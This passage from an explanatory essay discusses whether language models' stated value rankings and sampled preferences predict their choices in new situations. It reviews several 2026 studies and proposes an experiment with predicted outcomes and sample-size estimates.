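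*Mind the Gap* put each model's stated ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it made Claude models' choices less consistent with theirs. If the models had firm rankings and only failed to recall them, including them in the prompt should have helped. However, a list of 16 values may just be hard to apply to a complicated case.

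A mismatch may also come from poor planning. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate what a model values from how well it pursues it. Part of their method scores an action as

value of an action = expected gain now + δ × expected value of what follows

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the model gives to the future. Suppose that taking extra fish from a shared lake gains a player 3 points now and costs it 5 points next round. A player with a δ of 1 scores this at 3 − 5 = −2 and leaves the fish. A player with a δ of 0.5 scores it at 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and takes them, although both players value the outcomes in the same way. The method also allows for random choices and for a habit of repeating the last move.

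Abels and colleagues had models play three games in which private gain conflicted with the good of the group or the environment. They also gave the models 15 standard tests of the preferences involved in these games. The preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played. But a description of a model fitted to its choices in one game helped predict its choices in the others.

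This would be hard to explain if the models improvised everything. Something that the standard tests missed carried over between the games. It may not have come from the models' weights, because the experimenters gave the models personas with 24 different sets of priorities. A persona described as caring about the environment can lead to similar choices in three games because the same description is in every prompt. The study estimates how random a model's choices are but doesn't test whether less random models are easier to predict.

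### Measuring the spread first

An experiment could test these explanations directly by measuring the spread first, predicting choices in new situations, and checking whether the predictions are more accurate where the spread was low. The new situations should differ from the original question in more than wording, and each should be presented in a fresh conversation.

The method in *Social Priors* (2026) would suit the first step. It uses the same kind of choice as Wang and colleagues, but takes the answer from the probabilities of the first token, "A" or "B", with the tasks in both orders. This gives the split for a one-token choice without the sampling error from drawing only 20 answers. The paper's 60 core tasks, half creative and half tedious, would provide 900 pairs like the researcher's. She could also reword the question to test whether sampling stability or perturbation stability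 is the better predictor.

For the second step, she could let the model choose its own work from a longer list, or have it plan an afternoon for a user who has time for only one of the tasks. She should write down her predictions before collecting these choices. She should also vary one feature that might matter, such as whether the user has a deadline.

If a model chooses the creative task in 90% of samples when nobody mentions a deadline, and half of the new situations have a deadline, the explanations predict different results.

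| Explanation | New choices predicted by the original answer | New choices predicted when the deadline is also known |
|---|---|---|
| One preference plus noise | 90% | 90% |
| A preference that reverses under a deadline | 50% | 90% |
| Improvised answers | About 50% | About 50% |

The last column has to come from tasks she did not use to work out the effect of the deadline. Otherwise, she could fit a rule to improvised answers.

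The spread of the answers provides a further check. If the answers come from one noisy preference, the more common answer should match about 60% of the new choices after a 60/40 split and about 90% after a 90/10 split. If the model improvises, its most consistent answers should predict new choices no better than its most variable ones. If the preference depends on the deadline, more consistent answers should predict better only in situations where the deadline matches the one in the original question.

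Several things could make low-spread answers seem to predict behaviour better than they do. A low temperature would make nearly every answer consistent, even where the preference is weak. Pairs that include a harmful task would have little spread and be easy to predict, because the model would refuse the harmful task in every setting. New situations that closely resemble the original question would also favour low-spread answers, since a model that answers "metaphors" 95% of the time will do much the same when the question has hardly changed. The researcher should therefore use harmless tasks and report results for situations close to the original question separately from results for more distant ones.

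Slama and colleagues' data would already allow a rough version of this test, because it includes five answers to each pair of entities and separate advice about the same pairs. If the advice agreed with the preference more often for pairs with five identical answers than for pairs that split 3 to 2, the spread would have some predictive value. The comparison should use pairs that are equally far apart in the overall ranking, because a wide gap could produce both the identical answers and the advice that agrees with them.

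A full experiment doesn't need to be very large. About 120 predictions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% accuracy for variable answers and 85% for firm ones. The researcher's own split is harder to test, because a model with a steady 70% preference for metaphors would choose them about 14 times in 20 new situations, compared with 10 times if it had no preference. She would need about 47 different situations for an 80% chance of telling these apart.
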